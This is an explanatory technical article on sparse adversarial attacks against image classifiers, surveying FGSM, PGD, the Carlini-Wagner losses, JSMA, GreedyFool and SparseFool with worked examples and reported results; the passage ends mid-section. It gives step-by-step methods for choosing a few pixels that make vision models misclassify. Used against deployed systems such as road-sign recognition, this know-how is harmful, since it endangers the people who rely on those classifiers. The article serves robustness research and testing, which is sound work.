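# Sparse adversarial attacks on image classifiers: how a few pixels are chosen, masked and transferred between models

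## What an adversarial example is and how a gradient produces one

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The classifier is a neural network that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "stop sign". To a person, the altered image looks unchanged except, at most, for a few odd specks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which act on a finished model while it is in use, unlike poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training.

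Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, which makes the attack dense. In a sparse attack, the attacker may change only a few pixels, though often by a large amount.

Researchers study this restriction partly because similar changes can occur in the physical world. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu) points to broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) gives the examples of raindrops that catch the sun on a stop sign and bright flowers in a field that lead a drone to spray pesticide in the wrong place. These scenarios are motivation rather than evidence, since an optimiser chooses which pixels to change and raindrops are not placed that way. Testing is a stronger reason. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) describes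 sparse attacks as stress tests for classifiers. A network that withstands faint noise over the whole picture may still fail when twenty pixels change completely, and only a separate test will reveal this.

### Images, logits and gradients

A digital image is an array of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey picture of h by w pixels as a list of hw brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour picture has 3hw values, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change on the 0-to-1 scale is 1/255, or about 0.004.

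Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, so each picture has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values. Early papers also used MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits.

From an image $x$ the network computes one raw score per class, the logit $Z(x)_i$. A function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities:

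$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest value. A loss function $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log F(x)_y$. The loss is 0.01 when the correct class has probability 0.99 and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01.

Training uses the derivative of this loss with respect to the network's parameters, and changes the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and takes the derivative with respect to the image. The result, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, is an array of the same shape as the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding value increases. Brightening a pixel raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if its entry is negative. Changing a pixel whose entry is near zero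 has little effect on the loss at first, but may have more once other pixels have changed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network.

### The attacker's problem

The perturbation δ is the change that the attacker adds to the image. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong answer ($C(x+\delta) \neq y$), while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer $t$ ($C(x+\delta) = t$). On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target, which is why Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

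In both cases $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1, and δ must be small. Researchers put the second demand in two ways. Modas and colleagues look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)$$

The alternative fixes a budget in advance and does as much damage as possible within it:

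$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \text{budget}$$

The first kind of experiment gives a typical perturbation size, and the second gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

Everything then depends on what "small" means, and four measures are in use:

- The L0 norm is the number of non-zero entries in δ. It is not a true norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged, and it ignores how large each change is.
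- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change. A bound on it amounts to a magnitude limit ε on every pixel value.

Carlini and Wagner note that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. Dense attacks usually work under an L2 or L∞ limit, while sparse attacks work under an L0 limit, which caps the number of changed pixels at a budget k. The L0 limit makes optimisation much harder because a pixel count has no useful gradient.

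Conventions for counting changed pixels differ. Carlini and Wagner, and Zhong and Liu, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an early sparse attack, counted every changed colour value separately, so a pixel with all three values changed counted as three. Budgets under the two conventions cannot be compared without conversion.

Pixel counts also mean little without the image size, so papers often report density, the share of pixels that an attack changes. Changing 20 pixels of a 32 by 32 image gives a density of 2%, while changing 200 pixels of a 224 by 224 image gives 0.4%. Song and Jung set a target density of 10% on ImageNet, or about 5,000 pixels at that resolution, and researchers still call the attack sparse. Their density is an average over many images, so a single image may exceed it, whereas a pixel budget limits every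 image.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model it attacks. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, an assumption meant to test the system against the worst case. In a query attack, the attacker submits a series of inputs and sees only the model's outputs, either labels or confidence values. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model they control and then tries it on an unseen victim model. Under NIST's scheme, query attacks are black-box, while transfer attacks can be black-box or gray-box, depending on whether the attacker knows, for example, the victim's architecture or the kind of data it was trained on.

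### From the first examples to projected gradient descent

Fooling a classifier on purpose is older than deep learning: spammers were slipping "good words" past linear filters by 2004. For deep image classifiers the discovery came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label $t$ and solved

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

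The first term keeps the change small, and the second pulls the prediction towards $t$. The general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS minimised this objective, and a search over the constant $c$ found the balance at which the label only just flipped. On ImageNet, the altered images looked the same as the originals. In one well-known set, AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich. An image altered to fool one network often fooled others too, which makes transfer attacks possible.

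L-BFGS is slow, since every image needs its own long optimisation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near $x$. A small δ changes the loss by roughly the sum of $\delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for value $i$. If no value may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of all the $|g_i|$. Values with tiny gradients therefore move as far as values with large ones.

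This crude step worked surprisingly well. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deeper model of the time, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, a perturbation that changes each input by ε, with signs matched to the weights, moves the score by εmn. The limit ε stays fixed while n grows with the image's resolution, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise of the same size barely changes the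 score because its contributions mostly cancel.

This explanation does not describe a deep network exactly. Networks built from the common ReLU unit are piecewise linear, which means they apply a different linear function in each region of the space of images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and that the straight path between them, in the gradient-sign direction, was markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, followed the target's logit along such adversarial paths for a thousand test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results can both hold, since a line with many slight kinks may still be nearly straight. The linear approximation is good enough for an attacker if the steps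 are short.

That proviso leads to the next method. If the gradient is reliable only nearby, the attacker should take a small step, compute the gradient afresh and step again. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this:

$$x^{s+1} = \Pi\left(x^s + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^s, y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size and $s$ counts the steps. The projection Π returns the image to the nearest point that the budget allows. Under an L∞ limit this is trivial, because it only means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Multi-step attacks existed before, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard one. They began each run at a random point within the budget and treated the attack as one half of a contest:

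$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization problem for a given network, and adversarial training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the images the attacker found.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, attacks with more steps caused more errors. An adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With perturbations limited to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the one-step method would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

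Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, without outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence was empirical and concerned the L∞ limit, and evaluators now prefer ensembles of attacks to any single one. The conjecture offers no assurance under a pixel budget, where Zhong and Liu report that plain PGD, with its projection adapted to an L0 limit, is very likely to get stuck on poor solutions.

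Networks without special training are still easy to fool for an attacker who can compute their gradients. In 2026 tests by Song and Jung, four white-box sparse attacks at densities of 10 to 13% succeeded on at least 99.95% of the images that a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had classified correctly.

### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

Gradient attacks need a quantity to push up or down, and cross-entropy is not always a good one. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and settled on the gap between logits. For a targeted attack, the attacker minimises

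$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the logit of the strongest rival class minus the logit of the target. If these are 12 and 7, the loss is 5, and it reaches zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0 the loss stops falling there. A larger κ lets it keep falling until the target leads by κ, so κ = 5 pushes the attack towards a lead of 5. For an untargeted attack, the difference becomes $Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i$, the lead of the correct class over its nearest competitor.

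The benefit comes from bypassing softmax. When a network is very confident, softmax pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that small changes to the image barely move them. For a loss built on the softmax output, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$, roughly a millionth, around the original image and about one half near the closest adversarial example. Because the gradient varies so much, no single constant $c$ can balance such a loss against the size of δ over the whole path. On 1,000 MNIST cases with random targets, the optimiser found an adversarial example 44% of the time using the gap between probabilities and every time using the same gap between logits.

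Defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, gave almost no protection against the new attacks, which succeeded on every image. Many later attacks, including sparse ones, reuse the margin loss, but it doesn't always improve results. Zhong and Liu tried a related, rescaled loss under a pixel budget, saw no gain and kept cross-entropy.

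### What a pixel budget changes

A linear example shows how the two kinds of limit differ. Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels and a score that is a weighted sum of their values, where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The weights are also the gradient of the score. A dense attack with ε = 0.03, close to the limit of 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 experiments above, moves each pixel by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score. This raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. Noise of the same size with random signs would typically change the score by about 0.03, a hundredth as much.

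Now suppose the attacker can change a pixel by 0.5 but must change as few pixels as possible. Each changed pixel contributes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so a gain of 3 takes 600 pixels, or 6% of the image. That share is 0.03 divided by 0.5. As long as all the weights are equal, it doesn't depend on their size or the image's resolution, so an image with ten times as many pixels needs ten times as many changed.

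If 100 of the 10,000 weights are raised to 0.1, the dense attack's effect on the model's output grows only slightly, to 9,900 × 0.01 × 0.03 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 3.27. The sparse attack now shifts the output by 0.05 with each of the 100 heavily weighted pixels it changes, so 66 of them are enough to match the dense attack.

| | Dense, equal weights | Sparse, equal weights | Sparse, unequal weights |
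|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 10,000 | 600 | 66 |
| L1 norm | 300 | 300 | 33 |
| L2 norm | 3.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| L∞ norm | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in score | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |

In general, the dense attacker gains ε times the sum of all the gradient sizes, while the sparse attacker gains the permitted step times the sum of the k largest. Sparse attacks therefore need fewer or smaller pixel changes when a few pixels account for much of the classifier's sensitivity than when that sensitivity is spread evenly over the picture.

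A real image adds two complications. First, the network's gradient changes as the pixels change, so a prediction from the starting slope is less reliable for a move of 0.5 than for one of 0.03. Second, brightness must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, however steep its gradient. Dense attacks can mostly ignore these limits because few of their small changes cross them, but Modas and colleagues showed that the limits can make a sparse attack fail on most images. An L1 version of an existing attack, DeepFool, fooled the network VGG-16 on almost all ImageNet images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, about 19 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. However, many of the new values were outside the valid range. When Modas and colleagues clipped them to that range, the success rate fell to 13%, and clipping at every step of the attack didn't improve it.

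## Ranking pixels by their gradient

If a classifier's score were linear in the pixel values, an attacker could find the smallest sparse attack by sorting the pixels once, by slope times the distance each can still move. In a neural network, each change to the image alters the slopes, so the ranking is out of date after the first change. Trying every combination is also impractical, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten pixels from a CIFAR-10 image. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes finding the smallest set as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

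Attackers therefore settle for a greedy search. They change the pixel that currently ranks highest, then compute a new ranking. The search can start with an empty set and add pixels, or start with every pixel in the image and remove some.

### JSMA: adding pixels in pairs

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, builds the set up. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it for targeted attacks. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. A loss gradient holds one number per pixel, while the Jacobian holds one per pixel and class, so an attacker can see separately what a pixel does to the target class and to all the others. For target $t$ and pixel $i$, let

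$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial Z(x)_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial Z(x)_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The saliency of a pixel that the attacker intends to brighten is then

$$S_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| & \text{if } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta_i < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JSMA gives a pixel a nonzero score only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other classes' outputs. Papernot and colleagues got better results with logits than with softmax probabilities. But logits don't have to add up to one, so raising the target's logit doesn't guarantee that the sum of the others falls. This leaves very few single pixels that meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pixels in pairs.

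This example uses an image of four grey pixels and a classifier with two classes. The correct class has a logit of 7 and the target class has a logit of 1. The slopes of pixels A and B below come from an example by Papernot and colleagues, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Pixel | Brightness | Slope of target (α) | Slope of correct class (β) | Saliency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
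| B | 0.3 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

When pixels are scored one at a time, D scores highest. A is excluded because brightening it also slightly raises the model's output for the correct class, and B is excluded because brightening it also slightly lowers the output for the target class. To score a pair, the attacker adds the two pixels' slopes before applying the tests. A and B together have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which pass both tests and give a score of 26.55. The next best pair, A and D, scores 17.4.

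The attacker sets A and B to full brightness. If the slopes stayed constant throughout the change, the target's logit would rise by 5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.65, to 4.65, and the correct class's logit would fall by 4.12, to 2.88, so the label would flip after one step. If the label doesn't flip, the attacker computes the Jacobian at the new image and picks another pair from the unused pixels. The attack stops when the network outputs the target label, when it reaches a cap on the number of changed pixels, or when no pixels are left.

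Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network, using 30,000 MNIST digits and targeting all nine wrong labels for each. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the 784 pixels, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. Targets 1 and 7 were the hardest to reach and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest, which fits an attack that can add strokes to a digit but not erase them. A version that only darkened pixels succeeded 64.7% of the time. The changes were easy to see, but people could usually still read the digits. In an online study, participants correctly named the digit in 90% of images with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 71% when more pixels were changed.

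The pair search takes a lot of computation on large images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, which a computer can score quickly. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations. They reported JSMA as failing on all of ImageNet, because its success fell dramatically without the pair search. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) shows one ImageNet image on which a version that changed a single value at a time had made no progress after more than 3,000 iterations. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), a visualisation tool for adversarial attacks, sped up the search with a heuristic approximation of comparable accuracy.

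JSMA's scoring rule wrongly treats a change in any logit as equally important, even for a class with no chance of winning. In Carlini and Wagner's example, brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15. JSMA would not brighten that pixel, even though the least likely class would stay far behind. The original attack also needs a target label and a fixed direction, either brightening or darkening. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, proposed variants that need neither.

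### The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack: removing pixels

Carlini and Wagner worked in the opposite direction. Their L0 attack begins with every pixel in an allowed set and shrinks the set until the attack no longer works. Each round has four steps:

1. Run a dense L2 attack that may change only the allowed pixels, and obtain a perturbation δ that produces the target label.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the margin loss at the altered image $x+\delta$.
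3. For each allowed pixel, multiply the gradient by the change, $g_i \delta_i$. The size of this product estimates how much the pixel contributes to the attack.
4. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value, remove it from the allowed set and start again.

When the L2 attack fails, the last successful image is the result.

The product in step 3 matters because a large change to a pixel may have little effect. Suppose the L2 attack moved one pixel by 0.5 where the slope is 0.1, and another by 0.1 where the slope is 2. Their contributions are 0.05 and 0.2, so the attacker freezes the first pixel, even though it moved five times as far. Carlini and Wagner also tried ignoring the gradient and freezing whichever pixel had changed least, but this simpler rule ended with 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

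On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average to reach a randomly chosen target, while the better of two JSMA versions changed 45. For the hardest target of each image, the averages were 33 and 100. JSMA's average of 45 is higher than the 32 pixels that Papernot and colleagues reported, but the networks differed, and Carlini and Wagner counted successes regardless of how many pixels changed. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs classified by Inception-v3, the attack always succeeded. Of 89,401 pixels, it changed an average of 48 when any wrong label would do, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely one. The last figure is nearly 6% of the image, which is sparse only compared with attacks that change most pixels.

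The attack is slow because it repeats the optimisation in every round, and freezing strictly one pixel per round would take about 89,000 rounds on an ImageNet picture. Carlini and Wagner start each round from the previous solution rather than from the original image, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. They also begin with a very small value of the constant that weighs the loss against the size of δ, and double it until the attack succeeds. With these measures, the L0 attack ran about as fast as their single-start L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much slower on ImageNet. It took two to ten times as long as a JSMA implementation that they had already made 50 times faster. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

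### GreedyFool: adding, then removing

GreedyFool, the attack by Dong and colleagues, adds pixels to the set it alters until the label flips, then removes the unnecessary ones. It also favours pixels where people are unlikely to notice changes.

A visibility map guides the choice of pixels by giving each one a value between 0 and 1, where a high value means that a change would be easy to see. Dong and colleagues obtain the map from two networks trained against each other. The first produces a map that sets how much random noise each pixel receives, with less noise where visibility is high. The second is trained to distinguish the noisy image from the original. A penalty on high values prevents the first network from marking every pixel as fully visible, which would add no noise. The finished map is then used to give each pixel a weight $w_i$, which is 0 for the most visible 30% of pixels,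 1 for the least visible 25%, and in between for the rest.

The adding stage starts from an empty mask $m$ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the margin loss at the current altered image.
2. Among the pixels not yet in the mask, find those with the largest $w_i |g_i|$ and add them.
3. Move all the pixels in the mask, old and new, in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the changes to the magnitude limit ε.

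Each round adds one pixel if the limit is at least 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. With a lower limit, the first round adds one pixel, the second adds two, the third adds three and so on, to save time.

Once the label has flipped, the removing stage takes the pixel with the smallest change and restores its original value. It scales the remaining perturbation to a series of strengths from 1 up to ε and runs all the resulting images through the network in one batch. If any of them still fool the network, the weakest becomes the new adversarial image. Otherwise, the stage restores the pixel's change and marks the pixel as necessary. The stage ends when every remaining pixel is marked. Ranking only by size of change made Carlini and Wagner's attack use extra pixels, but it's less harmful here because GreedyFool's steps are proportional to the gradient, so a small change usually means a small slope,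 and because the attack tests every removal before accepting it.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, with no effective limit on how much each pixel could change, GreedyFool fooled Inception-v3 every time, changing a median of 27 pixels and a mean of 62. SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, needed a median of 80.5 and a mean of 148. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of images take far more pixels than the rest. On CIFAR-10, the median was 4 pixels for GreedyFool and 13 for both SparseFool and JSMA. Targeted attacks remained hard, with 15.5% reaching the chosen label on ImageNet with a budget of 200 pixels and 84.9% with 1,000. Attacking an ImageNet image took about five seconds. These counts are for undefended convolutional networks of the 2010s.

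Dong and colleagues also switched parts of the attack on and off, with changes limited to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The adding stage alone used 537 pixels on average. The removing stage brought this down to 427, so about a fifth of the pixels the greedy search added were redundant. Switching on the map as well, to make the changes less visible, raised the mean to 552. It also reduced the accuracy of a network trained to spot altered images from 75.4% to 67.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

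Dense attacks commonly keep only the sign of the gradient, with little loss of effectiveness. When Dong and colleagues did the same in GreedyFool's adding stage, the mean number of changed pixels rose from 537 to 1,149. They suggest that a dense attack adds up so many small changes that a rough direction is good enough, whereas a sparse attack changes only a few hundred pixels and needs each one to contribute.

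### Where ranking breaks

All of these rankings use the slope at one point to predict the effect of a large change. Papernot and colleagues' smallest example shows how wrong this prediction can be. They trained a network with two inputs to compute the logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the first input held at 1, the output jumped from 0.11 to 0.95 as the second rose from 0.37 to 0.43. The slope was small when the second input was near 0, so a ranking made there would put that input last, although raising it to 1 flips the output. They regarded such flat regions as relatively safe from attack, which is reasonable for small changes, but a sparse attacker can cross the whole flat region in one move.

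JSMA is the most prone to this error because it changes each chosen pixel to its limit in one step and never revisits it. Smaller changes would keep the slope more accurate, but Papernot and colleagues found that the attack then needed more pixels. The saliency score also doesn't account for how much a pixel can change. If pixel A in the toy image had started at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the pair would still have scored 26.55, but the gap of 6 between the logits would have shrunk by only 4.34, too little to change the label.

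Césaire and colleagues deal with both problems. They rank each colour value by its slope times the distance it can still move, then test ten random sizes of change to the top-ranked value on the network and keep the best. The slope therefore determines only where to make the change, and the measured outputs determine its size. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a version that could either brighten or darken changed 17.0 colour values on average, against 29.7 for one that could only brighten. Both versions are still greedy, picking one value at a time and never reconsidering it. A slower attack named after Brendel and Bethge, which follows the boundary between correct and wrong classifications, changed only 8.3 values, about half as many as the better greedy version, but needed 1,927 passes through the network per image instead of 99.

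Attacks that revisit their pixels depend less on any single gradient. GreedyFool computes a new gradient in every round and adjusts all the pixels chosen so far, so it can correct the size of an early change. Carlini and Wagner use the gradient at the altered image to estimate each pixel's contribution. Restoring a pixel changes it as much as altering it did, so this estimate can be just as wrong as one made before the pixel was altered. The next run of the L2 attack tests the estimate and can adjust the remaining pixels to compensate for the restored one.

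Interactions between pixels affect adding pixels to a perturbation differently from removing them. In the AND network, with both inputs at 0, raising either one alone achieves nothing, so an attacker who adds one input at a time has no reason to pick either. An attacker who starts with both raised keeps both, because lowering either one spoils the attack. JSMA's pairs don't solve the problem with adding, because a pair's score is only the sum of two slopes measured before either pixel changes. Larger groups would have the same weakness and take far more computation, since an MNIST digit has 80 million groups of three pixels.

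Redundant pixels cause the opposite problem. Suppose either of two pixels is enough to flip the label. An attacker who adds pixels picks one and stops. An attacker who removes pixels finds that each looks useless while the other is in place, and if both are dropped based on a single ranking, the attack fails. The attacker therefore has to test again after every removal, which accounts for much of the method's computation.

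Neither attack can swap one pixel for another. Carlini and Wagner's attack never restores a pixel it has frozen, and GreedyFool's second stage can discard a pixel but not replace it with a better one. Carlini and Wagner call their result minimal but possibly not minimum, because their attack can't shrink the set further but a different, smaller set may exist. Their search also stops at the first failed round, whereas GreedyFool marks a pixel as necessary if removing it fails, then tries the next. But GreedyFool can only rescale the remaining changes together, while Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack can choose a new value for each pixel.

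No direct test has compared which approach finds the smaller sets. The untargeted ImageNet averages are 48 pixels for Carlini and Wagner and 62 for GreedyFool. Both are for the same type of network, but the images differ, and GreedyFool's visibility map prevents it from changing 30% of each picture. The averages suggest that removal finds sets at least as small but takes much more computation.

*AutoAdversary* (2022) attributes the weakness of all three attacks to choosing pixels separately from their new values. Each pixel's rank depends on the noise values in place when the ranking is computed, so different values might have led to a different set of pixels. The paper proposes making both choices in a single step.

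## Replacing the pixel count with a function that gradients can follow

A greedy attack chooses pixels one at a time and rarely reconsiders them. Gradient descent can instead adjust every pixel at once and reduce the number of changed pixels along the way. The L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels, has no usable gradient, so attackers replace it with a similar function that has one.

### Why the count defeats gradient descent

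Suppose an attacker has changed one pixel by 0.5. Reducing the change to 0.4, or even to 0.001, leaves the count of changed pixels at 1. The count falls to 0 only when the change is exactly zero. Its derivative is therefore zero for any nonzero change and undefined at zero, where the count jumps, so it gives an optimiser no signal to shrink the change.

A fixed pixel budget also makes the set of allowed perturbations non-convex, meaning that the straight line between two allowed perturbations can leave the set. Suppose an image has two grey pixels and the budget is one. The perturbations (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) each change one pixel, but their average, (0.4, 0.4), changes two and exceeds the budget. Under an L2 or L∞ limit, the average of two allowed perturbations is always allowed. If an attacker has found (0.8, 0) but (0, 0.8) would work better, moving there gradually within the budget means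 first undoing the whole change, which usually makes the attack worse. Gradient attacks under a pixel budget therefore tend to stay with the pixels they started with.

Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, point out that even without a neural network, minimizing a quadratic function plus a fixed penalty for each non-zero entry is NP-hard. They divide the workarounds into convex approximations such as the L1 norm, non-convex approximations that follow the count more closely, and exact reformulations. Attacks on image classifiers now use all three.

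### The L1 norm and SparseFool

The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, falls at a constant rate as a change shrinks to zero, which favours solutions with many exact zeros. Suppose an attacker must raise a linear score by 0.3 using two pixels with slopes of 1 and 0.5. Changing only the steeper pixel takes a change of 0.3, changing only the other takes 0.6, and any mixture has a total in between. Minimising the L1 norm therefore changes only the steeper pixel, whereas minimising the L2 norm changes both, by 0.24 and 0.12.

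The limits on brightness complicate this, as the failure of the L1 version of DeepFool showed. SparseFool, the attack by Modas and colleagues, builds those limits into the search. It treats the decision boundary, the surface where the network's label changes, as a flat plane near the image. It then works as follows:

1. Run DeepFool, a dense attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and takes the shortest L2 step to the boundary. It stops just past the real boundary, at a point $x_B$.
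2. At $x_B$, compute the gradient $w$ of the new class's logit minus the original class's logit. The plane passes through $x_B$ at right angles to $w$.
3. Take the colour value with the largest $|w_i|$ and move it until the image reaches the plane or the value reaches the end of its valid range.
4. If the image hasn't reached the plane, exclude that value and continue with the next largest $|w_i|$.
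5. Check the network's label. If it hasn't changed, return to step 1 from the new image.

For example, suppose three grey pixels have brightness 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and their entries in $w$ are 4, 3 and 1. If the changes, weighted by $w$, must add up to 3, the first pixel would have to rise by 0.75 to cover this alone. It can rise by only 0.5 before reaching the maximum brightness of 1, so it contributes 2. The second pixel covers the remaining 1 by rising about 0.33, and the third doesn't change.

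One pass would be enough if the boundary were a plane, but real boundaries are nearly flat only close to the image. A sparse perturbation moves the image a long way in a few directions, often to where the boundary has curved away. Repeating the loop corrects for this. Modas and colleagues also aim beyond the boundary, at a plane through $x + \lambda(x_B - x)$ with λ of at least 1. With λ = 1.5 in the example, the distance grows to 4.5. The first two pixels can contribute at most 2 and 1.8, so the third must rise by 0.7. Higher values of λ use more pixels, but they fool the network more often and in fewer passes. They set λ to 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10.

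On CIFAR-10, SparseFool fooled a ResNet-18 on every image by changing a median of 1.27% of the pixels, about 13, in 0.69 seconds. JSMA changed 3.91% and took 8.73 seconds. On ImageNet, SparseFool fooled four networks every time by changing 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels, in five to ten seconds per image. As a control, Modas and colleagues set the same number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, which fooled the networks on only 10 to 18% of images.

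These solutions were still far from the smallest possible. The one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients, needed only about two pixels, or 0.2% of the image, on the same CIFAR-10 network. However, it took 167 seconds per image and was tested on 100 images. Modas and colleagues attribute the gap to the L1 substitute and the flat approximation, which is most accurate for images already close to the boundary.

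Minimising the L1 norm can select more pixels than necessary, even when the classifier is exactly linear. Suppose the score must rise by 0.5. One pixel has a slope of 1 but can increase by only 0.1, and another has a slope of 0.9 and can increase by 0.9. Changing the second pixel alone requires a change of 0.56, while changing both requires a total of 0.54, so the two-pixel solution has the lower L1 norm.

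SparseFool also did much worse in the later tests reported in *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024). Against an undefended WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on only 57% of images, and the median perturbation changed all 3,072 colour values. The original tests used different networks, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The implementation or its default settings may be the cause.

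### How sparse L1 attacks really are

An L1 limit permits sparse perturbations but doesn't require them, although researchers often describe attacks under such a limit as sparse. A budget of 4 on the 0-to-1 scale allows an attacker to change four colour values by their full range, or 1,020 values by 1/255 each. Kanzow and Weiß give an example from finance, in which the fractions of a portfolio held in each stock add up to 1 if there are no short sales, so the L1 norm is 1 whether the money is in one stock or in hundreds.

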